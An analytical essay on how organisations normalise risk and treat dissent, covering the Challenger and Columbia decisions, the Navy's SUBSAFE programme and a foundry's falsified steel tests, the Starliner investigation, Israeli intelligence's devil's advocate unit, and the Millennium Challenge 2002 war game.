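Each of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract.

On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers predicted from the weather forecast that the O-rings would be at about 29°F (−2°C) at launch the next morning. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and afterwards the engineers had found soot behind one of the primary O-rings, a sign that gas had got past it. In a telephone conference that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F.

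Marshall's managers attacked the reasoning. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He had some grounds for complaint, since Thiokol was proposing a new limit on the eve of a launch, and its own charts showed that gas had also got past an O-ring at 75°F. Thiokol's managers asked to leave the call for a few minutes, and one of them told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then recommended a launch without polling their engineers. Marshall didn't mention the argument to the officials who made the final decision. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

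Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, later testified that a contractor normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but at the meeting that night the engineers had to show that it wasn't.

They might have come close with the data they already had. The argument that temperature didn't matter rested on the flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, added the flights without damage. Heat had damaged O-rings on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The commission drew the line between warm and cold after seeing the data, which makes the pattern look a little stronger than it is.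 The undamaged flights hadn't seemed relevant to a discussion of damage, but nobody had hidden them.

### Estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. For the main engines alone, Marshall's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000.

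The managers based their number on the need for the shuttle to be safe rather than on experience with rockets. A safety officer at the launch range had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets, or about 1 in 24, and thought that great care might bring the rate just below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that because the shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

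Feynman suggested that managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government money coming, or may have sincerely believed their figure, which would mean they had hardly been talking to their engineers.

The shuttle flew 135 times and NASA lost two orbiters, or about 1 in 68 flights. Two losses are too few to establish the true rate precisely, but they are enough to reject the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. At that risk, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would be less than one in a million.

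### How O-ring damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch Challenger for years and found that managers had mostly followed the rules. They had gradually redefined an anomaly as normal, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarises her account, and she called this the normalisation of deviance. Vaughan described a sequence that NASA and Thiokol repeated many times. Engineers saw a sign of danger, formally recorded that the risk had grown, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew, and its safe return became part of the evidence at the next review.

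The boosters' design allowed for no hot-gas damage to the O-rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They tested rings with deeper damage, found that these still sealed, and accepted the erosion. More rings came back eroded in 1984, and the engineers began to treat erosion within a certain limit as expected. In 1985 gas got past several of the primary rings and on one flight eroded a backup ring too. Marshall then made the problem a formal constraint, which barred each launch unless someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. Mulloy waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's.

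Each step looked reasonable to the people who took it, because it went only slightly further than the last one. One argument was that the rings had a safety factor of three, since the erosion had gone about a third as deep as a cut that made a ring fail in tests. Feynman objected that a safety factor is meant to provide a margin for a part that suffers no damage in normal use. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary lorry, the design has failed and the bridge has no margin left, even if the lorry gets across.

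Feynman also noticed that reviewers had applied the criteria for flight less and less strictly, arguing that earlier flights had survived the same risk. Those flights were weak evidence of safety. After 24 flights without a loss, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk of loss per flight was below about 12%.

Vaughan's idea is easy to apply too freely in hindsight. A machine as complicated as the shuttle always has anomalies, and NASA would never have launched if it had stopped for each one. By 2003 the agency was tracking 5,396 hazards and had put 4,222 of them in its most serious category. Accepting an anomaly can be sensible if engineers know what causes it and how bad it can get. They did not know either well enough about the O-rings, but NASA kept flying the shuttle while they tried to find out.

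### Foam strikes on Columbia

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed anything that could damage the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. But foam fell off on the first flight in 1981 and on most later flights for which NASA had pictures. Technicians repaired the heat shield after each landing, so NASA came to treat foam damage as a maintenance issue. The Board found that over 22 years managers had come to accept foam strikes as normal.

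In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off the tank and dented part of a booster. NASA assigned people to study the loss but launched again before they had an answer. Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, two missions after the October strike. About 82 seconds into the flight, foam from the same area of the tank hit the shuttle's left wing.

Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team wanted pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. The Board found that managers had decided before any analysis began that there was "no safety-of-flight issue expected", and that everyone knew this was the official position. The managers saw no need to photograph damage that they thought technicians could repair after landing. They also believed, without having studied the question, that nothing could be done for the crew if the damage was serious. In effect, the engineers had to show that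 the wing was damaged before they could get the pictures that would have shown it. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

By then, more than 110 flights had survived whatever foam had hit them. But even 111 flights without a loss to foam would show only, with 95% confidence, that the risk was no more than about 1 in 37 per flight.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board devoted a chapter, *History As Cause*, to the parallels with Challenger. The chapter, which Vaughan largely wrote, warned that retirements, resignations and transfers wouldn't be enough to solve NASA's problems. Most of the managers from 1986 had left by 2003, and their successors had made a very similar mistake.

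### A safety office on the programme's payroll

NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The Board found that NASA's safety staff had said little about foam at any level.

NASA's safety offices got most of their money from the programmes they oversaw. The shuttle programme decided how much safety work to buy from the safety office at each NASA centre, so a manager with a tight budget could buy less. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held four roles across the programme, the centre and headquarters, which made him responsible for independently assessing his own work. The shuttle programme manager had one person on staff for safety.

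Safety officers also had little capacity to do their own analysis. They could either approve what the programme's engineers gave them or argue in a meeting against people who had more data and more staff. Many probably shared the general belief that foam was harmless, and those who didn't had little evidence to disprove it, so their silence doesn't show that they feared for their budgets. Independent funding would have made it safer to object, but without engineers to spend it on, they would still have had little evidence to support an objection.

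NASA had received similar criticism before. The Rogers Commission recommended an independent safety office in 1986, and NASA created one at headquarters but left most of the money with the programmes. GAO reported in 1990 that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation. In 1999 a team NASA had appointed found that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify greater risk. In 2002 another group proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed for every launch, so that it could block any launch.

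Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that advises both NASA and Congress, after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. In 1996 the panel reviewed a plan to hand much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor and found no unacceptable new risk, but the Board later concluded that the contract had weakened NASA's engineering and made its safety system more complicated.

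### What SUBSAFE requires

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people on board. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan told Congress after the Columbia accident that the Navy believed a pipe joint had burst and flooded the engine room (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). Spray then shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the air lines that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

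The Navy had evidence of the weakness before Thresher sailed. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors used a new ultrasonic method to check joints when this didn't delay the work. They checked 145, and 14% were substandard. If the unchecked joints were no better, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

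The Navy began the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE, less than two months after the sinking. Its only aims are to keep water out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with reactors, weapons and fire. SUBSAFE isn't responsible for mission success, so its staff have no reason to accept a weaker hull in return for a more capable ship.

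Under SUBSAFE, only objective quality evidence counts towards certification. Sullivan described this as a statement of fact about an item's quality, based on verifiable observations, measurements or tests. For a weld, it might include records of the metal's origin, the welder's qualification and the result of an inspection. An experienced engineer's confidence in the weld doesn't count. If the records are missing, the Navy can't certify the weld, however good it may be. The programme's safety assessments are also deterministic. They check whether a part meets a fixed requirement and don't produce a probability of failure such as 1 in 100,000.

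SUBSAFE divides power among three parties. The programme manager controls the money and schedule but can choose only among designs that the technical authority finds acceptable. The technical authority sets the requirements and considers any exceptions. A separate safety office checks that the work and its records meet the requirements. The Board considered this separation crucial because a manager responsible for cost and schedule will naturally be sensitive to both.

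| | SUBSAFE | Shuttle programme in 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exceptions to requirements | Need approval from the technical authority and the compliance office | Easier to obtain |
| Pressure from budgets | Relatively little | The programme manager weighed safety against cost and schedule |
| Checks before approval | A separate organisation verified compliance | The programme controlled both engineering and safety |
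| Lessons from accidents | Extensive training on lost submarines | Informal, with a voluntary database |

The Navy's separate nuclear reactor programme had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its people since 1996. The Board noted that NASA had not used any of its own accidents to train new engineers in this way.

Before a new or overhauled submarine goes on sea trials, SUBSAFE's auditors check a sample of its records and installed equipment. They also periodically visit shipyards, engineering offices and contractors to see whether their procedures are sound and whether people follow them.

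When the programme began, the Navy limited each submarine's depth and manoeuvres until an independent party had recertified it. These limits kept the submarine from doing its full job, so its commanders had a strong reason to get the work done. The destroyers in Japan, by contrast, could keep sailing on missions with expired certifications if they had a written plan.

### How much the record proves

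Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, an average of one every three years, according to Sullivan. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. No submarine certified under SUBSAFE has sunk, and the Navy had postponed the full SUBSAFE work on Scorpion and had not certified it.

The earlier period is a poor baseline for comparison because it includes primitive boats from the First World War and accidents in the hurried conditions of the Second. Between 1945 and SUBSAFE's start, the Navy lost three submarines: Cochino after a battery explosion, Stickleback after a collision, and Thresher. Only Thresher sank from the kind of failure that SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. Had such losses continued at that rate, one every 18 years, the chance of none in the 63 years since would be about 3%. But the Navy started the programme because of Thresher,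 so a count that ends with that loss is bound to make the earlier rate look high. If the true rate was one loss every 40 years, the chance of no such loss by luck alone would be about 21%.

Submarines also improved in other ways, with better steel, better pumps and more experience of nuclear power. Britain's Royal Navy, which has a much smaller fleet, hasn't lost a submarine at sea since 1951. A record of sinkings doesn't measure dangers outside SUBSAFE's scope, such as the fire that killed three men on USS Bonefish in 1988.

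Better evidence comes from an accident that a submarine survived. In 2005 USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died and the bow was wrecked, but the pressure hull held and the crew brought the submarine to the surface. SUBSAFE is supposed to guarantee both. The accident shows that the hull and the ballast system worked in an emergency, but one case can't show what would have happened without the programme.

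The Board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verifies the Air Force's rockets before launch. It reported a failure rate of 2.9% for rockets launched with this review, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets. The review may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups may have included different designs, and mature designs fail less often than new ones.

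The Board chose three organisations with good records and asked what they had in common. To learn whether an independent technical authority prevents accidents, it would also have needed to look for organisations that had one and failed anyway. The argument for separation still seems good to me, since it is hard to see how a manager under a deadline could be the best judge of exceptions, but the record alone can't establish how much separation helps.

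SUBSAFE has also had lapses. Sullivan told Congress that a review in the mid-1980s found complacency after years of success, and that people had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. The loss of Challenger made the review more urgent. The Navy had already given the programme a more independent safety office in 1985.

### The foundry that falsified its tests

The clearest known failure of SUBSAFE's evidence rule happened at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that cast steel for submarine hulls and later belonged to the company Bradken. From 1985 to 2017, its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 productions of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy, according to The Day's *Metallurgist admits faking steel-test results for Navy subs*. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced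 to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that the parts were destined for 30 submarines.

Many of the false results came from toughness tests at −100°F (−73°C). Thomas told investigators that she may have changed them because this was "a stupid requirement", the Associated Press (2020) reported. The Navy wanted steel that would survive a collision or an explosion. Steel becomes more brittle under a sudden blow, as it does in the cold, so a very cold test gives some margin against both, even though no ocean is that cold.

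The fraud worked because she produced the evidence herself. An auditor who compared the foundry's certificates with the Navy's requirements would have found that they matched, since she had changed failing numbers into passing ones. Confirming that the laboratory had the right equipment, a written procedure and a qualified director would not have revealed the false numbers either. The rule that evidence must be verifiable helps only if somebody verifies it, in this case by testing the steel again.

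Even a few new tests might have exposed the falsified results. If half of the productions would have failed a new test, the chance that five chosen at random would all pass is about 3%. The chance of escaping detection would have been higher if some of the steel with falsified results was good enough to pass, but a small programme of surprise tests would have had many opportunities over 32 years to find a bad production.

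The fraud came to light when a metallurgist training to replace Thomas, who planned to retire in 2017, noticed suspicious results, according to the Associated Press. The company fired Thomas and told the Navy about the discrepancies. But according to the Department of Justice, it misleadingly suggested that fraud wasn't the cause, which made it harder for the Navy to assess the danger.

Bradken paid $10.9 million to settle the case. Casiano (2022) reported that the Navy spent $14 million and 50,000 hours of engineering work assessing the parts, so the settlement did not cover the Navy's costs. Thomas pleaded guilty and received 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine. Prosecutors did not allege that any hull had failed, but that is little evidence of how the steel would have behaved in the collisions and explosions for which the Navy had specified it.

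### What NASA changed after Columbia

The Board recommended an independent engineering authority that would be responsible for all technical requirements and decide on all waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, an admiral on the Board, in Warwick's report for the aviation site FlightGlobal. The Board also wanted headquarters to fund the shuttle's safety staff and have direct authority over them.

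NASA opened its Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. The center's engineers can run their own tests and analyses of a programme's problems, which the shuttle's safety officers had seldom been able to do. NASA also created technical authorities and eventually divided them into three chains, for engineering, safety, and health and medicine. The authorities don't depend on programme managers for their funding. A manager who wants an exception to a requirement needs the agreement of the relevant authority, and if they disagree, either can take the matter to a higher level.

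On paper, this fixed most of what the Board had criticised. But NASA soon changed how it bought spaceflight. It had owned the shuttle and set detailed requirements for it. Under the Commercial Crew Program, which started a few years later, it hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station in spacecraft that the companies designed and owned.

### Starliner's crewed flight

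Boeing's Starliner launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed, and for a time the spacecraft could not move forward or fully control its direction. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked. After weeks of tests and argument, NASA decided to bring it home empty. The astronauts, who had expected to stay for eight to 14 days, returned on a SpaceX spacecraft in March 2025.

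NASA appointed an independent team to investigate and published the team's 312-page report in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes a history like that of the O-rings. Thrusters had also failed on Starliner's two uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. The investigations of those flights often stopped before finding a root cause, and sometimes accepted a fault as unexplained. Even before the 2019 flight, tests had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving this, "effectively mischaracterizing the severity and operational impact of the thermal risks", the investigators wrote.

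According to a summary of the report on the website New Space Economy, Boeing's ground tests were easier on the thrusters than a real flight because they cooled the thrusters between runs to save time and left out the heat from larger engines nearby. The spacecraft's sensors also recorded pressure too infrequently to capture short thruster firings, and engineers mistook some of the early failures for sensor faults.

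After the astronauts changed spacecraft, Starliner flew home empty. On the way, another thruster failed, this time in the crew capsule, leaving a single working thruster for one direction of control. According to the investigators, anyone on board would have died if that thruster had failed too.

The investigators named three root causes, none of them a fault in a particular part, that help explain why NASA's engineers didn't insist on an answer before launch. NASA had taken a hands-off approach early in the programme, and Aerospace America reports that this "limited touch" left it without the knowledge it needed to certify Starliner. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate. And the programme wanted so much to have two companies flying astronauts that it accepted more risk. A technical authority can refuse an exception only if it understands what the exception involves. Likewise, the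 Engineering and Safety Center can analyse a thruster only as well as its data allow, and Boeing owned the design.

Schedule pressure also recurred. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Central Florida Public Media (2026).

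### The argument over the return

The investigators interviewed 66 people, and some of their accounts recall the night before Challenger's launch. Some NASA staff felt they had to prove Starliner unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Interviewees described managers who presented data too optimistically, and some interviewees saw this as lobbying. One compared raising an opposing view to "pushing a rock uphill". Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) adds that people berated safety engineers and ignored dissenting views.

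NASA described these debates differently at the time. In September 2024 Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, said, "I wouldn't say it was a yelling screaming kind of meeting," according to The Space Review. He called it a tense technical discussion, and officials said the decision to return without a crew had been unanimous. An interviewee later told the investigators, "There was yelling in meetings." Stich and the interviewee may have had different meetings in mind. But a unanimous vote can also follow weeks of bitter disagreement, and the public heard mainly about the vote.

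The decision itself was cautious, unlike those of 1986 and 2003. NASA's reforms may deserve some credit, since engineers with doubts had several routes to senior officials and prevailed. But NASA also had a SpaceX capsule that could bring the astronauts home, which made it much easier to listen to those engineers. In 2003 managers believed that no rescue was possible, so bad news about the wing seemed useless.

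NASA didn't declare a mishap or a "high visibility close call" after Starliner's thrusters failed. Doing so might have helped. A declaration would have moved responsibility for the investigation to NASA's safety office, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Instead, the programme kept control of the inquiry into its own spacecraft. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said it was unclear for far too long who owned the risk and who could decide.

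In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The category covers any accident that costs more than $2 million as well as the loss of a shuttle, so the label can make a mishap sound worse than it was. The classification ensures that NASA records the flight in its mishap database, where engineers on later programmes can find it.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had changed its view by then. A year earlier, it had commended NASA's handling of the mission, as Tribou reported in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the panel also wrote that open retaliation for raising a safety concern was "exceedingly unlikely" and that it had heard no evidence of it. That may well be true, but shouting at an engineer can discourage others from speaking up even when it isn't retaliation.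 The panel relies mainly on meetings, site visits and conversations with leaders, whereas the investigators interviewed line engineers about one mission and quoted them anonymously. In its next report, published in February 2026, the panel listed technical authority among NASA's biggest challenges, according to NASA, and asked the agency to require timely declarations of mishaps.

Isaacman was unusually blunt about his own agency. In a letter to staff that he also made public, he blamed leadership and decision-making more than hardware (NASASpaceflight, 2026). Such criticism was easier for him than it would have been for his predecessor, because he hadn't run NASA during the flight. He had also flown to space twice as a customer of SpaceX, Boeing's competitor. But the investigators had finished their work in November 2025, before he took office, so he can't have shaped their findings.

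NASA redacted the report where the law required it or Boeing directed it to, and many technical details are missing. The section on management has fewer gaps, so outsiders can judge NASA's behaviour better than Boeing's engineering. The Space Review quotes Boeing's reply that it had made "substantial progress" on the technical problems and changed its culture. Isaacman promised not to fly another crew on Starliner until engineers understood and corrected the causes. He also said that America benefits from having more than one way to reach orbit. According to the investigators, pursuing that same goal had led the programme to accept too much risk.

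## Officers appointed to disagree: Israeli intelligence and the Millennium Challenge exercise

The engineers who objected to launching Challenger believed what they were saying. An organisation can also appoint somebody to object, so that it doesn't depend on such people coming forward. Israeli military intelligence has had a devil's advocate unit since 1974, and the US armed forces assign officers to play the enemy in exercises.

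### The assumption of 1973

Israel's army relies heavily on reservists, so it needs warning of a war in time to call them up. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, before the army had called them up. The Agranat Commission, the state inquiry that followed, blamed what Israelis call "the conception", a fixed assumption held by Aman, the military intelligence directorate. Aman believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and cripple the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

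Both halves sounded sensible. But analysts who were sure that Egypt lacked the aircraft it needed could explain the troops gathering along the Suez Canal as an exercise, and any further buildup as a larger exercise.

In 1974 Aman created a control department to check and contradict its other branches' assessments, according to the magazine Al Majalla. Its nickname, *ifcha mistabra*, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite turns out to be true." The Mossad and the Shin Bet, Israel's foreign and domestic intelligence services, also gained analysts who could take their own estimates straight to political leaders. Still, according to *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (Roll, 2025), every public commission that has examined the question has been concerned that Aman's dominance crowds out competing analysis.

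The unit's chief could write to senior decision-makers in the army and the government, so Aman's analysts could not stop a contrary paper from reaching them. But he could not make anyone act on it. The Israeli analyst Shmuel Bar writes that Aman reduced the number of officers in the unit and lowered its commander's rank, and that the unit had lost its relevance by October 2023. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* puts the unit's staff at only a handful.

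### Four warnings in three weeks

By 2023 a new conception had taken hold that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred and did not want a major war. But the head of the devil's advocate unit warned four times in the three weeks before 7 October that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report described in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings were papers he sent in late September to all the senior decision-makers in the army and government. On 7 October Hamas attacked across the border, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages.

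Israeli intelligence had some warning of the attack, although the first reports claimed it had none, as CTC Sentinel (2024) notes. Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had watched Hamas practise storming a mock army post. In its report on the drills, the unit warned that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages, according to Lawfare. A sergeant in the unit, known publicly as V, emailed senior officers in late September or early October to warn that Hamas was determined to carry out its plan. A lieutenant colonel replied to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me," according to the Institute for Defense Analyses.

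The Israeli army has published inquiries into its own failures, including one into the night before the Hamas attack, when there were five warning signs. Officers put Hamas's activity down to the group's general worries, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. As in 1973, officers made the mistake of accepting an innocent explanation for each sign because it fitted what they already believed. The inquiry blamed no individuals, and the outgoing chief of staff left any disciplinary decisions to his successor.

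Israeli intelligence remembered its error of 1973. Two weeks before the attack, Unit 8200's commander warned his staff in a letter that the same error could happen again, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024).

### Wrong or ignored?

Israel would need better critics if the devil's advocate unit had agreed that Hamas was deterred, but published accounts mostly suggest that the unit was right and nobody acted. In that case, better critics won't help much, and the remedy has to start with the people who receive the unit's papers. However, the unit's warning that Hamas might soon start a confrontation was much less specific than a warning that thousands of men would break through the fence on a Saturday morning, so a general who fully believed it might have expected rockets instead.

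Some caution is also needed because much of what the public knows comes from leaks, and the leakers may have wanted to shift blame. Many of the records will probably stay classified for decades.

Readers had a reason to discount the unit's warnings because its job was to disagree. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a major attack in a given month is 2%. An analyst who is free to agree or disagree would raise the alarm in 60% of the months before an attack and in 5% of other months. Her alarm is 12 times as likely if an attack is coming, so it should raise a reader's estimate from 2% to about 20%. A devil's advocate has to write the contrary paper whether or not an attack is coming, so the paper's existence should not change the estimate. Only the evidence in the paper can do that, and a busy reader who knows the paper was required may not read the evidence.

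The chief of the unit seems to have meant what he wrote, since four warnings in three weeks is a lot for somebody who disagrees only because it is his job. His readers could have noticed this if he normally wrote less often. Sergeant V had no duty to disagree with anyone, so her alarm should have been taken more seriously than his, but her low rank counted against her.

### Van Riper sinks the fleet

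Congress ordered the Millennium Challenge exercise, and Joint Forces Command, the US headquarters that developed new ways for the services to fight together, ran it from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It cost $250 million, involved 13,500 people and combined computer simulation with live troops at nine sites. The exercise tested "rapid decisive operations", the idea that a force with much better information could win quickly by striking the points that mattered most. One of the tools it tested was operational net assessment, which studied the enemy as a set of connected systems to predict how it would react.

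*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) is based on interviews with most of the senior officials. The American side, Blue, had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. The enemy, Red, resembled Iraq or Iran and had 90 people under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who distrusted the new concepts. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, picked Van Riper because he was a "devious sort of guy". Kernan told reporters before the exercise that it was "free play" and that Red could win.

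Van Riper had reason to want that promise, because in a smaller exercise the year before, the controllers had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that the smaller exercise had supported its concepts.

Blue issued an ultimatum that Red could not accept. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and decided to strike first. He assumed that Blue would intercept his radio and telephone traffic, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his control towers signalled to aircraft with lights. Once the American fleet entered the Gulf, he fired missiles at it from the shore, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed its ships. In the simulation, 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, sank within ten minutes.

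### What the controllers reversed and forbade

That August, Van Riper wrote a secret report on the exercise, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Department of Defense, 2002). It gives dates and quotes the controllers' messages. The table combines it with Zenko's account.

| Subject | What the controllers decided | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunken ships | Only four counted as destroyed, none of them a major warship or amphibious ship | Blue needed a minimum number of ships to continue |
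| Fighting at night | Red could not start a major attack; from 29 July Blue could | Blue had too few staff to play around the clock |
| Chemical weapons | Refused on 29 July and again on 1 August | Out of character for Red's commander; later, secrecy |
| Air defences | Red had to expose them so that Blue could destroy them | The live landings had to go ahead |
| Four disputed islands | Red's troops on two of them had to surrender | Blue could not muster enough force to take all four |
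| Red commander's hiding place | Written into the script daily from 5 August | Blue had failed to find him |

Zenko says that Kernan had the virtual ships refloated, but he does not mention that four stayed sunk. On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper told his team to follow them, stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser.

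Van Riper was hardly neutral, but his report is more careful than his later interviews, in which he called the exercise a sham. He rated each restriction's likely effect on the assessment of the concepts and called several effects minor. He thought the damage came mainly from the scripting after 29 July, when Blue no longer faced an enemy who could think and win.

Van Riper also describes how evidence for a concept could be manufactured during the exercise. In a review on 1 August, Bell cited a planned special forces operation as a sign that operational net assessment worked. According to Van Riper's report, the information behind the operation had come straight from the controllers, who later "reversed-engineered" the operation to link it to the database.

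### The case for restarting

Kernan and Major General Dean Cash, who ran the experimental side, answered the criticism in September 2002 (Department of Defense transcript, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Kernan argued that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. He said the live transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, and he could not send thousands of people home just because their simulated ships had sunk.

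He also thought the model had been unfair to the Navy. The real ships had to sail in training lanes close to the American coast, and the software put the simulated ships equally close to Red's coast, where the Navy said it would never have fought. The controllers had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems because the systems kept shooting at simulated airliners and merchant vessels.

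These flaws make the figure of 19 ships doubtful. Van Riper's report deals with a different flaw. The model had prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. To correct for this, a retired naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile from his own assessment of the battle, and the losses fell by only one ship. That correction doesn't address Kernan's point about the range. The obvious test would have been to rerun the battle with the ships over the horizon and their defences switched on. Kernan himself called the freedom to stop and repeat a battle the great advantage of simulation.

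However, the modelling flaws don't explain why Blue's staff failed to see the attack coming. A Blue intelligence summary of 15 July had noted that Red was practising simultaneous air and surface missile strikes on an important American ship. Red then rehearsed with two-thirds of its aircraft the day before Blue's deadline, and Van Riper noticed no reaction. Cash said that the controllers could see Blue's staff missing the signs, although its commander sensed something, and he admitted that operational net assessment had "obviously" failed. That failure was probably the most valuable finding of the exercise, and it remained valid after the ships were refloated.

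The restart itself was reasonable. Bell's team learned from the first defeat and fended off Red's next attacks, which it could not have done with its fleet sunk. The danger in refloating ships is that people may forget why they sank. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) describes a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which umpires cancelled the sinking of several aircraft carriers to avoid offending their superiors. The US Navy then sank four of those carriers.

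The later restrictions are harder to defend. Kernan explained the ban on chemical weapons by saying that a real commander would have waited for the contamination to clear, and he had no time to wait. That is a good reason to hold the landing on schedule, but not to leave the contamination out of the results. The controllers could have recorded that Red had delayed the landing by some number of days, then run it anyway for the troops' benefit.

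### What officials told the public

The Army Times published Van Riper's complaints in August 2002. General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that "the money was well spent" (Nextgov, *Intercepts*, 2002). He also said he absolutely believed that nobody had rigged the exercise. Kernan told reporters that "we did not preconceive anything", but that he wished he hadn't used the phrase "free play".

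Zenko writes that officials claimed to have validated all 11 major concepts. Kernan's September briefing was more modest, and he was more honest about the concepts than about how he had tested them. He put forward only two of the four main concepts for approval, a permanent joint headquarters and a group to coordinate with civilian agencies. He said of effects-based operations, a central part of the theory, "it ain't ready yet".

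The U.S. Joint Forces Command's 752-page *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the exercise "a major milestone" and the command's most realistic assessment of the concepts so far. According to Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, it also described the loss of the carrier group as "moderately unsuccessful". Yet the report acknowledges that the controllers had restricted Red "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the script ensured Blue's victory. Joint Forces Command had reached Van Riper's main conclusion, but the report did not become public until 2010 or 2012 (accounts differ).

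Van Riper gave six copies of his own report to senior leaders and heard nothing back. Jones asked for its release in 2013. The Pentagon declassified part of it in 2024, after a review by five agencies, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

Despite the public denials, Bell learned from his defeat. He said that Van Riper had done exactly what he was supposed to do. Bell estimates that he ordered the creation of at least 20 red teams in his later commands.

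### Experiments with sincere and appointed dissenters

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, recalls that in 1998 she began testing, with groups of four people, whether critics need to believe their own objections to be useful (*How to Make the Best Decisions*, Spirituality & Health, 2018). *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played the part, and found that the sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions. One plausible reason is that people can dismiss an argument its speaker may not believe, while a colleague who really disagrees and won't give in makes them wonder whether they have missed something.

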